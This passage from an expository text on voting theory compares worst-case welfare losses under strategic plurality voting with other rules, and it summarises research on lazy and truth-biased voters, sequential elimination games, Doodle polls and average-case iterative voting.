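| Plurality, equilibrium reached from honest ballots | at most 25.1 | at most 9.1 |
| Dictatorship | 4,996 | 1,999 |

Among deterministic rules, allowing this kind of manipulation therefore leads to a much smaller worst-case loss than preventing it. The comparison depends on voters starting with honest votes and changing them one at a time, which an ordinary election with a single secret ballot doesn't ensure. A series of opinion polls before the vote would come closer to these conditions.

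Other assumptions about voters give worse results. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014) studies "lazy" voters, who abstain if they can't affect the outcome, and "truth-biased" voters, who vote honestly in that case. Neither habit rules out bad equilibria, and the loss in honest score can still grow in proportion to n. For example, suppose one lazy voter votes for a candidate who wins ties, and all the others prefer the same rival. The others abstain because any one of them could only create a tie, which the rival would lose.

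Changing the procedure doesn't necessarily help either. In *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022), voters take turns striking out candidates and correctly foresee each other's moves, but the best candidate's Borda score can still be about n times the winner's. *How Bad is Selfish Doodle Voting?* (Anthony and Chung, 2018) studies polls in which people mark all the times that suit them. Even if nobody marks a time they like less than one they leave unmarked, the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

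Worst-case results may again be too pessimistic. In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021), Kavner and Xia measure welfare separately from plurality scores. A winner ranked first by just one fewer voter than the honest winner can be much worse for the voters, because first places don't show how everyone else ranks the two. But according to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), they found that when all rankings are equally likely, repeated strategic voting raises average welfare above that of the honest plurality winner.
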